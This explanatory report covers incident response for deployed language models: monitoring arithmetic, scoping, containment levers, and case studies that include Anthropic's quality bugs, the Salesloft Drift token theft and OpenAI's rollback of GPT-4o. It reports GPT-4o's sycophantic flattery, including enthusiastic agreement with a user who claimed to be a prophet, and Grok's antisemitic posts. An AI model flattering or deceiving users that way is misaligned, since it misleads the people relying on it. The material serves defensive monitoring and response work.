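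The retailer should not rely on the provider for records it lacks. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from its developer platform for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. Customers approved for zero data retention can have that content excluded. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company, which makes the Claude models, does not store conversation content from its developer platform by default, except for its most capable models. If its safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even under a zero-retention contract. If the retailer had such a contract and asked the provider about an odd answer from last Tuesday, the provider would probably have no text to examine.

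Zero retention also makes some attacks harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. They could miss somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to an OpenAI manager in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's remedy is to check related interactions automatically, with the text stored on the customer's own systems or encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only a limited warning. Anthropic instead requires 30 days' retention for its strongest models, though *Covered Models* describes a planned option to keep that data in cloud storage the customer controls. Both measures mainly target misuse,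 so the retailer would still have to look for false refund promises itself.

Thirty days of logs may be too little for an investigation. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This duty probably won't cover the support assistant, but six months would be a reasonable target where privacy law allows it.

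Even a complete log may not reach the people who need it, because it may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, cites this problem. The retailer could hold the only evidence of a fault in the provider's model and be unable to send it.

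### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the support assistant fails in 1 of every 5,000 conversations, or 100 times in 500,000. A monitor, perhaps a second AI model that reads every conversation, catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the sound conversations. Staff receive about 5,090 alerts, of which 90 are real failures, or fewer than 2%. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 170 hours.

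The monitor's false alarm rate, though low, produces many false alerts because conversations without a failure outnumber failures by about 5,000 to one. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 5,550 of the conversations without a failure. Nelson and colleagues recommend tuning monitors until false positives and false negatives reach acceptable levels, and filtering events down to a number that people can review. The table shows how some filters would perform here.

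| Method | Alerts | Real failures among them | Share that are real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on every conversation | 5,089 | 90 | 1.8% | 10 |
| A second check with the same accuracy and independent errors | 131 | 81 | 62% | 19 |
| A second check that repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 1,081 | 81 | 7.5% | 19 |
| One monitor, only on the 25,000 conversations with a refund promise | 339 | 90 | 27% | 10 |

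A second check helps most when it uses different evidence. Two language models might both flag a conversation because the shopper is angry, so the second would confirm many of the first one's mistakes. Comparing the promise with the order database would avoid that problem. Both versions of the second check miss nearly twice as many failures, which may be acceptable for refunds but not for leaked addresses. Limiting the monitor to refund promises doesn't make it miss more refund failures, but it then misses every other kind.

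Staff can also read a random sample of the alerts. Reading 200 of the original 5,089 gives them about a 97% chance of finding at least one real failure, compared with about 4% for 200 random conversations. Sampling alerts is therefore an easy way to learn whether there is a problem and roughly how large it is, though tracing each affected shopper takes more work. Sampling is much less useful for finding the 10 failures that the monitor missed, because they are scattered among nearly 495,000 other conversations. The retailer would probably learn of those only from complaints.

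### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic faced these difficulties on a much larger scale in 2025, when three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse even though the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes how the faults overlapped.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 25 August, engineers misconfigured another group of servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions or made obvious errors in code. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The fault sometimes made the system discard the most likely word.

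On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message.

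Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persisted. Engineers reversed the 25 August misconfiguration on 2 September and began correcting the routing on 4 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), stated that the company had opened the incident "last week", so the public declaration came about four weeks after the first fault. Logs kept for 30 days would have started to lose the earliest evidence on 4 September, the day the routing correction began.

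Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the problems users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that makes a programming error and then corrects it may still pass a test, even if the error would frustrate a user. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a standard change made that day.

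Privacy controls also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which were often the ones the engineers needed. User reports supplied some of the missing examples and showed patterns across uses. They also led Anthropic to a problem with Claude Opus 3 after engineers had rolled back the new code on a smaller model.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. Its new test for unexpected characters should be especially effective because such characters are easier to recognise than most failures. Thai script in an answer to an English question is rarely correct, and a simple program can find it.

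Anthropic had a similar problem the following year. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in its products: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. Anthropic again found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the reasoning bug from staff. A broader set of evaluations eventually found that the instruction to be brief had caused a 3% drop in performance on one test. The episode suggests that even a company with far more testing capacity than a retailer needs its users' complaints to find some failures. It doesn't show that the improvements promised in 2025 failed, because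 the changes were in the software around the model.

### Failures that nobody can reproduce

The compiler fault was unusually hard to study because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but suspected it had affected some of that model's answers, so it reversed the change there as a precaution.

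That was a reasonable decision, because failing to reproduce an output is weak evidence that it never occurred. Suppose a handler resends a shopper's exact message 300 times and gets a correct answer every time. With 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 1% for that message. It rules out even less if the provider has updated the model or the test runs on different hardware.

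The log is better evidence than a rerun, because if it contains the false promise, the failure happened, whether or not the assistant repeats it. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend reconstructing events from recorded interactions instead of running them again. Reproducing a failure is still useful for finding its cause and testing a repair, but the retailer shouldn't make it a condition for declaring an incident.

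A screenshot with no matching log entry is harder to assess. The shopper may have edited it, or the retailer may have failed to record the conversation. The handler can check whether the session exists and whether there are similar complaints, then leave the report open as a signal. If the handler closed it as "could not reproduce", a later, similar complaint would look like the first of its kind.

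### Criteria for the support assistant

Rao and colleagues heard at NIST's workshops that it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. Written criteria can supply part of that plan. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a method from OWASP's guide that scores an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five kinds of impact: AI performance, data confidentiality, availability, reputation and finance, and the effort of repair. The highest score sets the overall severity, so lower scores cannot offset one grave effect, as they could in an average. However, none of the five scores measures how many people were affected.

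The retailer could keep the highest-score rule and use three simpler measures. The numbers below are examples, and a larger shop might set them higher.

| Decision | Severity of one case | Shoppers affected by the same kind of failure | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and watch | Unhelpful answer, or a small sum at stake | Fewer than 20 | One message or payment puts it right |
| Declare the same day | Large sum at stake, or false advice about legal rights | 20 to 999 | The retailer has to find and compensate people |
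| Declare at once | Personal data exposed, someone in danger, or money paid to an attacker | 1,000 or more | Nobody can undo it |

Suppose the assistant gives one shopper another's home address. The retailer should declare an incident at once, even if only one person's data has leaked and the handler can't reproduce the failure, because the case reaches the top level for both severity and reversibility. If the only evidence is a credible screenshot, the person on call can assume it is genuine, declare an incident, and stand the team down if it proves false.

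Suppose the problem is false promises of small refunds. A single promise stays in the first row because the retailer can pay the refund. Staff then read 200 of the monitor's 5,089 alerts and find four more false promises. If the same 2% rate holds for all the alerts, about 100 shoppers have received one. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 260. Even 30 is above 20, so the retailer should declare an incident that day, although it has confirmed only five cases.

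If the retailer counted only confirmed cases, it would wait until staff had found 15 more. If it estimated the number instead, it would still need a reason to start sampling. Anthropic's first fault would almost certainly have passed a threshold of 1,000 people early in August, since the company serves millions of users, but nobody knew that the fault existed. The retailer could therefore use complaints as a trigger. For instance, three complaints about the same subject in a week could require somebody to read 200 alerts, which would take less than seven hours at two minutes each. This trigger would work badly for a decline too gradual for shoppers to notice, which would have to be detected with statistics on long-term trends.

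## Finding who and what a model failure has reached

When the retailer declares an incident over its assistant's false refund promises, handlers have only five confirmed cases. Before deciding what to switch off and whom to contact, they need to know how many more there are and whether any false promises have spread outside the chat.

### Exposed, misinformed and harmed

The blast radius of an incident is everything it has reached, including people, data, systems, documents and other models, from when the failure began until it stopped on every route. Engineers also use the term for how far a failure could spread. For example, Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, a software company's account of an attack, recommends assuming that access tokens will leak and limiting the blast radius in advance. Responders can use the potential reach to decide where to look, but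 they still have to find out what the failure actually reached.

For the people involved, the retailer needs three separate numbers:

- the exposed, who used the faulty version, whatever answer they got;
- the recipients, who got a faulty output;
- the harmed, who lost something because of it.

If the assistant held 500,000 conversations while the fault was present, everyone in them was exposed. Perhaps 1,000 of those conversations contained a false promise. Only shoppers who acted on the promise lost anything, for example by paying to post back a non-returnable coat.

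A failure can harm someone who was never exposed to it. If the assistant gives one shopper another's home address, the victim is the person who lives there. If she has never opened the chat, a search limited to the assistant's users would miss her.

Public figures often measure only one of these groups. For example, Anthropic's figure of about 30% of Claude Code users measured exposure to its routing fault, and the number whose work suffered could be much smaller.

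### Where to search

Under RS.AN-08, the outcome on estimating an incident's magnitude, Nelson and colleagues recommend checking other potential targets for signs of an incident, as well as the known ones. They warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere indefinitely without the organisation knowing. For example, the support assistant might also run in the retailer's mobile app, which has its own copy of the system prompt. If staff corrected only the website's prompt, complaints could fall and they could close the incident while the assistant in the app kept promising refunds.

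A more careful search has four steps.

1. **Fix the time window.** It should start at the earliest time the fault could have been present, which is usually before the first complaint. If the retailer released a new fine-tune to a few shoppers on Monday and to everyone on Thursday, the window opens on Monday. It closes when the last chat on the faulty version ends.
2. **List the versions and routes in service.** The inventory and bill of materials should show most of them, but handlers also need to ask about trial releases, backup systems and the app.
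3. **Follow each integration and credential.** For the refund tool, handlers first establish what its credential could reach, then check the payment system's own records for what it did. If the returns desk shares the credential, they have to check those payments too.
4. **Follow the outputs.** Staff may have pasted a wrong answer into a help document, which the assistant will then retrieve after engineers have fixed the original fault. They may have refused a return on the basis of its summary, or copied its code into another program. The retailer may also have saved the chats to train its next fine-tune, in which case it has to trace that model as well.

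The fourth step is the hardest because copied text is rarely labeled with its source. Searching for distinctive phrases helps, but it won't find decisions people made after reading an answer.

Nelson and colleagues also recommend reviewing and refining the first estimate of scope (DE.AE-04). The retailer could repeat the four steps whenever it learns something that changes the window or adds a route.

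### What each company can see

When a model is rented, no single company can find everything the failure has reached. The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts and privacy settings can change it.

| | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Which model version answered each request; faults on its servers; patterns across customers | The retailer's order records; what anyone did with an answer; often the text itself |
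| Deployer | The system prompt, retrieved documents, tool calls and customer accounts | Changes inside the rented model; the same fault at other shops |
| Downstream user | The answer and what it cost | Whether other people received it, and why it was wrong |

The provider is generally best placed to count the exposed, the deployer to count the recipients, and the users to report the harm. If the fault is in the provider's servers, the retailer should ask for the identifiers of the affected requests, which it can match to its own logs. If the provider says only that "some requests" went wrong, the retailer would have to search all 500,000 conversations. Gekker and colleagues want response frameworks to specify such handoffs between model developers, platforms and deployers.

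### Estimating the number of faulty conversations

When nobody can supply a list, the retailer can estimate the number from a random sample. This time staff should draw it from all conversations, not just those the monitor flagged.

Suppose staff read 3,000 of the 500,000 logged conversations, chosen at random, and find six with a false promise. That is 0.2% of the sample, which suggests about 1,000 faulty conversations in all. But six is a small count, and another sample might easily have contained three or ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 370 to 2,180, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true number at least 95% of the time.

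The estimate is precise enough to justify declaring an incident the same day, because even the bottom of the interval is far above the retailer's threshold of 20 shoppers. The top is above 1,000, the threshold for declaring one immediately, so the retailer should probably respond as if the top figure were correct.

Narrowing the interval takes much more reading. At two minutes each, 12,000 conversations would take about 400 hours instead of 100. If reviewers found 24 failures, the interval would still run from about 640 to 1,490. Harm is even harder to estimate this way. If two of the six shoppers lost money, the estimate of the total is about 330 people, with an interval from 40 to 1,200. Complaints and returns records would be a better source.

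The interval allows only for the luck of the draw. It leaves out several other errors:

- **Missing logs.** If the app held another 50,000 conversations that nobody recorded, the sample says nothing about them. At the same failure rate they would add 100 faulty conversations, but at 2% they would add 1,000 and double the total.
- **Reading mistakes.** If staff recognise only 80% of false promises, the best estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,250.
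- **Repeated cases.** One shopper may account for several faulty conversations, so 1,000 conversations could mean far fewer than 1,000 people.

Clustered failures cause trouble mainly when the sample isn't properly random. Suppose the 500,000 conversations took place over 100 days, and all 1,000 failures happened on three of them. To save effort, staff export six whole days and read 500 conversations from each. They have about an 83% chance of picking none of the bad days and finding nothing. If they pick one, they will find about 33 failures and estimate a total of more than 5,000. Drawing 3,000 conversations at random from the whole period avoids this problem, and noting the date of each failure might reveal the cluster.

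The retailer also can't work out whom to contact from an estimate. The sample identifies six of the affected conversations, and about 994 remain unidentified. A program could find the rest by comparing every refund promise with the order record and listing the false ones. The retailer could then check the list against the estimate from the sample. A list of only 200 names, for example, would suggest that the program had missed some.

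### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025, an attacker used an AI chatbot's access to steal data from hundreds of companies. The chatbot, Drift, belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Companies put Drift on their websites, and it uses OAuth tokens to connect to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft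 and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

In its first notice, Salesloft said the problem affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google's advisory of 26 August repeated this, attributing it to Salesloft. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues corrected it, reporting that the attacker had also used Drift's email integration on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*, and one victim may have been a former customer.

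For at least eight days, a company that used only the email integration had the vendor's assurance that it was safe. Superficial scoping risks this kind of false assurance, although revoking the Salesforce tokens had stopped the largest theft.

Elastic, a search software company, received no notification that the incident had affected it, but investigated because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce records were safe but that the attacker might have read one email inbox, which contained a few customers' potentially valid credentials.

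### How many organisations it reached

The published totals for the Drift theft measure different things. Krebs on Security (2025) gives Salesloft's figure of more than 5,000 customers, but that covers all its products, so it only roughly indicates how many were exposed. Google said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and it kept that figure after the scope widened. The Hacker News (2025) reports that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach affected them. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* later put the number of Salesforce instances at about 760.

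The figure of 22 probably greatly undercounts the victims, because it depends on which companies chose to speak. None of the totals is a count of those harmed. When the first reports appeared, Google's investigators had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in their current cases, but a thief can keep a password and use it later.

The totals also include only Drift's customers, while the damage could spread to those companies' own customers. Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services, used the chatbot on its website. The attacker copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August, then deleted the record of the copying job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. It wrote programs to search the stolen text for secrets and found 104 access tokens that customers could use to control their Cloudflare services. It replaced them all,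 saw no suspicious use, and notified the affected customers on 2 September.

This search needed evidence from several companies. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the breach on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the connections. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attacker had run. Only Cloudflare could search its support cases for its own tokens, and its customers were best placed to recognise any other passwords they had pasted into those cases.

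### Why access mattered more than the model

Nothing in the published findings suggests that the attacker manipulated Drift's model or that it gave a wrong answer. If responders had sampled its conversations, as the retailer did, they would have learned nothing about the theft. Replacing the model would not have helped either, because the tokens worked without it. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that one token stolen from Salesloft let the attacker reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

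This was largely an ordinary supply chain breach in which the AI was incidental, since a simple web form with the same permissions would have exposed the same records. Similar attacks have hit other kinds of software, including one on a market intelligence company in June 2026 (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). But companies give chatbots and agents access to customer records because it makes them more useful. When the cause is unknown, the retailer should therefore start its search with the assistant's credentials, even if the assistant's answers look normal.

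When an attacker uses old credentials, the incident can also have started before the earliest available logs. In November 2025, someone used Salesforce tokens belonging to Gainsight's integration. All 285 tokens that investigators examined were at least two years old, but Gainsight's logs went back only one year, and the investigators never established where the tokens came from. According to TechRadar, a member of the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft. The full set of tokens had existed in Gainsight's systems only around August 2023, which fits that claim poorly. If the claim were true, Drift's blast radius would include Gainsight's customers.

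### When anyone can copy the model

Salesloft at least had a list of customers and could revoke many of their tokens centrally. A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download has neither advantage. If it discovers that the model writes insecure code in certain situations, it can't sample conversations from the downloaded copies, because it doesn't receive their prompts or outputs. It also has no complete list of deployers to ask. The site that hosts the weights may count downloads, but these counts don't reliably measure use, because one company can download a file once and run it on 1,000 machines, and an automated test might download it 1,000 times without serving anyone. People can also pass copies on directly or fine-tune them under new names.

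Unlike a company that rents a model, each deployer can check the hash of its file against the faulty release and keep the file to test which prompts trigger the flaw. It has a good chance of finding its own exposure if it hears about the problem. The developer can help most by publishing the affected versions, their hashes and a test for the flaw, so that deployers can search for themselves as Elastic did. The developer's estimate of the blast radius will remain a guess, because the deployers who never read the notice are also the least likely to report that they have a copy.

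## Containing a misbehaving language model in service

The retailer's support assistant may still be making false refund promises while handlers count the shoppers who have already received one. Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. By that definition, the retailer has contained the incident when the false promises stop, even if nobody yet knows why the assistant made them.

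Nelson and colleagues also suggest considering how long a containment measure will last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one removed within two weeks, and a permanent solution. The retailer could send all questions about returns to staff for a weekend, then use a filter to block refund promises for the next two weeks. An end date is useful because people tend to forget both the workaround and the underlying fault once complaints stop.

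Containing an incident is separate from remediation, which means fixing the underlying fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) illustrates the difference with the example of someone who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. The company can contain the incident by disabling the person's account. If the person has already circulated the design, containment has failed for that design, but the company can still prevent a repeat by limiting the model to pre-approved customers. Remediation requires changing the model so that it no longer gives such help. This takes time, and the company has to test whether the change has caused new faults.

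### The 2023 toolkit and later additions

Much of today's list of containment measures comes from a paper that O'Brien and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. They credit an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues for a large part of their list. They had in mind catastrophes caused by the most capable models, and developers that control access to those models. Their measures fall into five groups: restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, restricting its uses, and shutting it down.

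*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats these measures as one of several layers of defence, needed because tests before release will miss some risks. It adds no new measures. In 2025, CoSAI added measures for the parts around the model, such as memory and the retrieval store, and included human review of outputs in its temporary guardrails.

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on two measures: changing the system prompt and returning to an earlier model. Neither has its own entry in the 2023 list, though O'Brien and colleagues do discuss earlier models, for example as a fallback for customers who lose access to the newest one.

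### Eight levers

The table lists the main levers roughly from mildest to most severe, with estimated times for a service like the support assistant.

| Lever | Who holds it | Time to effect | What it misses | What it breaks | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Provider and retailer, each with its own | Minutes | Rephrased attacks; faults nobody has described yet | Sound answers that resemble bad ones | Blocked text, if the filter discards it |
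| System prompt change | Retailer; the provider in its own chat products | Minutes to hours | Cases where the model ignores the instruction | Behavior that depended on the old wording | The old wording; the fault also becomes harder to reproduce |
| Rate limit | Provider and retailer | Minutes | Harm that takes one message; attackers with many accounts | Service for heavy but honest users | Requests refused before logging |
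| Account suspension | Retailer for shoppers; provider for retailers | Minutes | Faults with no attacker; attackers who open new accounts | Service for innocent people who share the account | The attacker's next moves; chat history, if suspension deletes it |
| Switching off a feature or tool | Retailer for its tools; provider for its features | Minutes | Harm done by text alone | Work that depends on the feature | Unfinished jobs and temporary memory |
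| Restriction by region or user group | Provider and retailer | Minutes to hours | Everyone outside the group; people who hide their location | Service for the whole group | Chats that users can no longer open and report |
| Rollback to an earlier checkpoint | Provider; retailer only among versions on offer | About a day for a large service | Faults that the older version shares | Products adjusted to the newer version | The faulty version, if nobody keeps a copy |
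| Withdrawal of the model | Provider; retailer can withdraw its own assistant | Minutes to close access | Copies elsewhere; answers people have saved | Everything built on the model | The model and its records, if the company deletes them |

The order is only approximate. For instance, switching off the refund tool might inconvenience fewer shoppers than a badly designed filter. If the retailer turned its monitor from the earlier example into a filter on all 500,000 conversations, it would block 90 of the 100 failures and about 5,000 sound conversations. Each wrongly blocked conversation would interrupt a shopper, whereas the monitor's false alarms only wasted staff time. Applying the filter only to the 25,000 conversations with a refund promise would reduce the number wrongly blocked to about 250.

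Changing the system prompt is quick but can cause a new incident, as Anthropic's instruction to write shorter answers did in April 2026. The instruction limited the company's coding tool to 25 words between tool calls, according to LeadDev, and Anthropic removed it after four days. Emergency edits usually get less testing than planned ones, so the retailer should at least try the new wording on a few hundred saved conversations.

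Rate limits work best against abuse that needs many attempts. Suppose an attacker has to try 1,000 messages before one makes the assistant reveal an address. A limit of 20 messages an hour stretches the attack to 50 hours, which gives staff a chance to notice it. An attacker with 50 accounts, however, needs only one hour. Rate limits can't selectively reduce false promises that the assistant makes at random, because halving the number of conversations halves the useful answers as well as the false promises.

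Who suspends an account affects how many people lose access. The retailer can block one abusive shopper, but the provider may see only the retailer's key, and revoking that would stop all of the assistant's conversations. O'Brien and colleagues note that the users of products built on a model are harder to identify than the developer's paying customers. The retailer could reduce the risk of every shopper being cut off by sending a coded identifier for the shopper with each request.

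A company can switch off one feature of a misbehaving chatbot, as xAI did with Grok in July 2025. An update had made Grok follow discarded instructions, and it posted praise for Adolf Hitler on the social network X. xAI froze Grok's account on X, but people could still use the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Freezing the account was a reasonable first step because the discarded instructions affected how Grok interpreted posts on X.

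A model is easiest to withdraw when it is new. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days because it invented facts. Few products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once many businesses have built on a model. They suggest contracts with exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

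CoSAI advises copying the evidence first, which takes little time for most of these measures. The retailer can save the system prompt in seconds and run a few dozen test questions on the faulty version before switching. If shoppers' addresses are leaking, it shouldn't delay the switch to do this.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

OpenAI had warnings before it released the flattering GPT-4o update. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into the matter. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes what followed, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

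OpenAI had several candidates for the April update. In a test with a small share of users, people preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong, because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and its other evaluations looked good. It decided the team's impressions were not enough to hold back a version that users liked.

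The sources allow a fairly close timeline of the release and the response:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began sending the update to users.
- **Friday 25 April.** The rollout finished. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and feedback.
- **The weekend.** Users posted examples of the flattery. In one screenshot described by Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, a person claimed to be a god and a prophet, and the model responded with enthusiasm.
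- **Sunday 27 April.** Altman admitted publicly that recent updates had made the model too flattering, CTV News reported. OpenAI decided to withdraw HH and changed the system prompt late that night.
- **Monday 28 April.** Staff met in an improvised war room to look for the cause. The rollback began, in the evening by Altman's account.
- **Tuesday 29 April.** Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, he hoped, later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces the post.

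The faulty version of GPT‑4o was available to everyone for about two days before OpenAI changed anything, and to some people for about five days before it was removed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The system prompt update only contained the problem, though it was easy to mistake for a fix and CoSAI lists such updates under eliminating root causes. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which an outsider had extracted from the model. The old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee wrote that the original system message had had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote", which suggested that the wording was to blame. OpenAI later said that the wording was not the cause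 and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. An improvement after a prompt change is weak evidence about the cause, because an instruction can suppress a behavior that came from training.

The rollback was also only a partial fix, because OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which also flattered users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The next default model, GPT-5, was less inclined to agree with users, but OpenAI did not release it until August. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that a developer removing a model from the market also pull previous versions when it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem.

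OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The announcements could also help deployers, because a retailer that knows when a model changed can compare that date with the date of its first complaints.

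### Acting early or waiting

Handlers rarely have strong evidence at the point when a containment measure would do the most good. Nelson and colleagues want them to balance a quick recovery against watching the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. For example, a team might redirect an attacker to an isolated copy of the system to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with lawyers first, and warn that the attacker could break into other systems during the delay.

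A rough calculation helps to show when weak evidence is enough. Acting is worth it if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *s* is the share of the harm that the lever stops, *H* is the hourly cost of the harm if the fault is real, and *C* is the hourly cost of using the lever.

Suppose the support assistant seems to be paying five strange refunds an hour, at $50 each, so *H* is $250. Revoking the refund tool's credential stops them all and costs $50 an hour in overtime at the returns desk, so the retailer should do it if the chance of a real fault is above 20%. A filter that stops 90% of the refunds and costs $10 an hour is worth using if that chance is above about 4%. Shutting down the whole assistant costs perhaps $1,000 an hour in lost sales, so the refunds alone would not justify it even if the fault were certain.

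This calculation agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' advice to set a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for severe measures, such as shutdown. It can also favor waiting. If the chance of a fault is 10% and an engineer can find out for certain by reading logs for an hour, waiting costs $25 on average and revoking the credential costs $50. The calculation works much less well for leaked addresses or dangerous advice, because repaying money cannot undo the harm.

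Acting early has drawbacks beyond the lost service. After several false alarms, staff start to ignore the next one, and customers may move to a competitor. An attacker who loses access also learns that somebody has noticed. But some failures happen too fast for people to confirm them before acting. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, where a software fault lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012. Grok's failure was slower. Its faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the team noticed bad responses the next morning. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m., at least three hours after staff saw the problem.

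Automatic triggers can shorten such delays if they measure the right thing. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving unrelated answers to 15% of requests, rising to 30% over the next hour. The company automatically restricts access when users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go to software. If the 3% is a share of all responses, the trigger works only once 30% of answers are bad, and only if everyone who sees a bad answer marks it. A trigger based on ratings would probably have worked even less well for GPT-4o, since users in the trial had liked HH.

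OpenAI could have acted on weak evidence with the least disruption before the release, when delaying HH by a week to write a test for flattery would have left users with the model they already had. The testers' warning deserved more weight than a report that the model seemed slightly odd, because they had named a specific fault, which OpenAI had told the model to avoid in its published principles. Slight oddness alone can't justify a delay, since a company that held back every update for that reason would release very little. After the release, changing the prompt on Saturday would have been a reasonable bet, since the change was quick and easy to reverse.

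### When the provider will not act

Suppose the false refund promises began when the provider updated the rented model, and the provider declines to roll it back. The refusal may be reasonable, because a fault in one conversation out of 500 at one shop hardly shows in the provider's overall figures, and a rollback could break the products of customers who prefer the new version.

The retailer can still use most of the milder measures, including changing its own system prompt and filters. If the provider still offers the earlier version as a separately named model, the retailer can switch back to it. Otherwise, the most dependable measure is to prevent the model from handling the subject it gets wrong.

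If 0.2% of the assistant's 5,000 daily conversations contain a false promise, that is 10 a day, probably all among the 1,000 conversations about returns. The retailer has enough staff to handle those 1,000 instead. If the software that sorts the conversations recognises 95% of them, about 50 a day still reach the model, and the retailer should expect one false promise every two days. This estimate assumes that the model makes false promises no more often in the conversations the software misses than in others about returns. That may be optimistic, because a confused message is harder to sort and harder to answer.

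This contains the incident without fixing it, and the provider may never supply a fix. Nelson and colleagues limit a temporary workaround to two weeks, which is a useful deadline here. By then, the retailer should either plan to keep staff on returns permanently or start testing another company's model. Changing provider is too slow to count as containment because the retailer would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new model.

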